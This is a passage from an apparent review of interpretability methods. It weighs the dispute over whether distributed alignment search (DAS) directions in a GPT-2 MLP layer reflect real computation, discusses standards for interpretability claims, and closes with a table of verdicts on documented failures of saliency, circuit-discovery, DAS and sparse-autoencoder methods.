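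They also point out that the toy network has another correct description. Since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂),

output = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this reading, the network copies its input three times and two of the copies cancel. Patching the mix changes one copy, so the output changes, as expected. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the toy network, but maintain that it is meaningful in a transformer, where a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the activations of different components.

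### The five questions applied to the dispute

Both sides want to know where a network represents something, so relevance isn't in dispute. It would be in dispute for fact editing, because an engineer who only wants GPT-2 to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can use a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues agree that using one isn't a fault in an edit.

The recorded answer for GPT-2 is that this MLP layer plays no real part in the task, and patching the whole layer supports this. But patching the whole layer would also have little effect if two of its parts cancelled each other out. As in the toy network, the main question is whether the answer is unique.

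Makelov and colleagues think cancelling parts are unlikely. They argue that every MLP layer between the component that writes a signal and the component that reads it probably contains such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A layer with random weights can't have learned to represent the order of the names.

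The two sides also score the result differently. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its behaviour, for instance if that name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's preference is much stronger, about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of it (on the logarithmic scale they use) leaves roughly 6 to 1, a large change for one component. So DAS would mislead a user who judged the direction by the change in preference, but a user who judged it by changed answers would have discarded it.

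Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction only had to reproduce the other run's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

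For carry-over, the suspect property is DAS's training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger change in the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. On movie reviews, an ordinary DAS direction just before the output of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire activation. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared in experiments on fourteen models. The excess comes largely from the objective, and it isn't peculiar to GPT-2 or to the names task.

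Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison doesn't settle whether such effects are illusions. In the toy network, patching the mix has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so there is no excess. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

Wu and colleagues accept that directions like the one in the MLP layer will be common. They call these directions facts about the network's geometry, and would regard a well-supported example as "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues hold that an effect isn't part of the network's computation if it appears only when an experimenter separates parts that normally vary together. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the open question of whether ordinary inputs can activate these routes, or only edits can. Either way, a large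 DAS effect alone isn't enough evidence that the network uses the layer.

### Standards for the claim itself

A tester can't run these checks on a vague claim. Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they grade four families of methods on each standard. None meets all three. They rate SAEs as not reproducible, partly because SAE features depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers found in chat text didn't generalize to web text.

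The predictive standard adds the most to the procedure, because it requires a claim to hold on inputs unlike those that produced it. Reproducibility is weaker, since guided backpropagation gives the same map every time, even when the map is useless. The grades are judgments not backed by experiments, and the "no" for attention on falsifiability seems too harsh, because Zhou and colleagues tested the claim that attention weights mark the important words, and it failed.

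Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a narrower standard for learned directions. Researchers should report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, and attribute any additional effect of the learned direction to the training objective. If only the learned direction has an effect, they shouldn't conclude that the network uses that place. This comparison takes only a few extra runs per example.

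It also helps to say which part of a claim failed. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting the network into components, describing them and validating the descriptions. If the description of an SAE feature is wrong, the describer may have made a mistake, or the SAE may have split the activations badly.

### Verdicts

A decisive failure in the table counts against a method only for the use named beside it. About half of the undecided cases depend on carry-over, so testers could make progress on them by changing one property at a time.

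| Failure | Condition in doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling transistors suggests that some belong to one game | None | Decisive, for finding what a part is for |
| Six patterns in the microprocessor's activity explain little | Carry-over | Undecided |
| Guided backpropagation maps hardly change on random networks | Fair scoring | Undecided |
| Guided backpropagation map hardly changes when a panda becomes a "busby" | None | Decisive, for explaining the choice of class |
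| Integrated-gradients maps without signs survive randomization | Fair scoring | Artifact |
| Integrated-gradients maps change when the images shift | Unique answer | Artifact |
| z⁺ maps are nearly the same for two classes | None | Decisive, for explaining the choice of class |
| SHAP and integrated gradients don't show whether the output rises or falls | None | Decisive, for recourse with a distant baseline |
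| Saliency methods do badly when a rule combines objects | Unique answer | Undecided |
| Attention weights miss the planted articles | None | Decisive, for ranking words by importance |
| An edge detector beats saliency methods on smoothed noise | Correct answer | Undecided |
| Maps highlight a watermark whether or not it was informative in training | None | Decisive, for detecting shortcuts without signs |
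| Integrated gradients miss part of the planted "house" | Correct answer | Undecided |
| ACDC with corrupted inputs misses edges in compiled transformers | Fair scoring | Undecided |
| ACDC finds one of two interchangeable heads | None | Decisive, for finding every component |
| EAP does badly on InterpBench | Carry-over | Undecided |
| Replacing each edge in turn scores 0.28 on a known circuit | Carry-over | Undecided |
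| DAS with unrestricted translations fits random models | None | Decisive, for finding a network's algorithm |
| DAS finds name order in an MLP layer of GPT-2 | Unique answer | Undecided |
| DAS directions have larger effects than the whole activation | None | Decisive, for ranking methods by effect size |
| GPT-4 misdescribes simple numeric functions | None | Decisive, for GPT-4 with that prompt |
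| GPT-4 misses concepts when it has no starting examples | Carry-over | Artifact |
| SAEs rebuild activations without finding the true features | None | Decisive, for judging SAEs by reconstruction |
| SAEs find only 7–9% of synthetic features | Carry-over | Undecided |
| SCR ranks a perfect SAE below trained ones | Fair scoring | Artifact |
| SAE features from random networks get good descriptions | None | Decisive, for showing what training produced |
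| The logit lens doesn't help to predict decision-tree models | Carry-over | Undecided |
| SAEs don't help to predict decision-tree models | Carry-over | Undecided |
| Activation oracles miss quirks in distilled students | Carry-over | Undecided |
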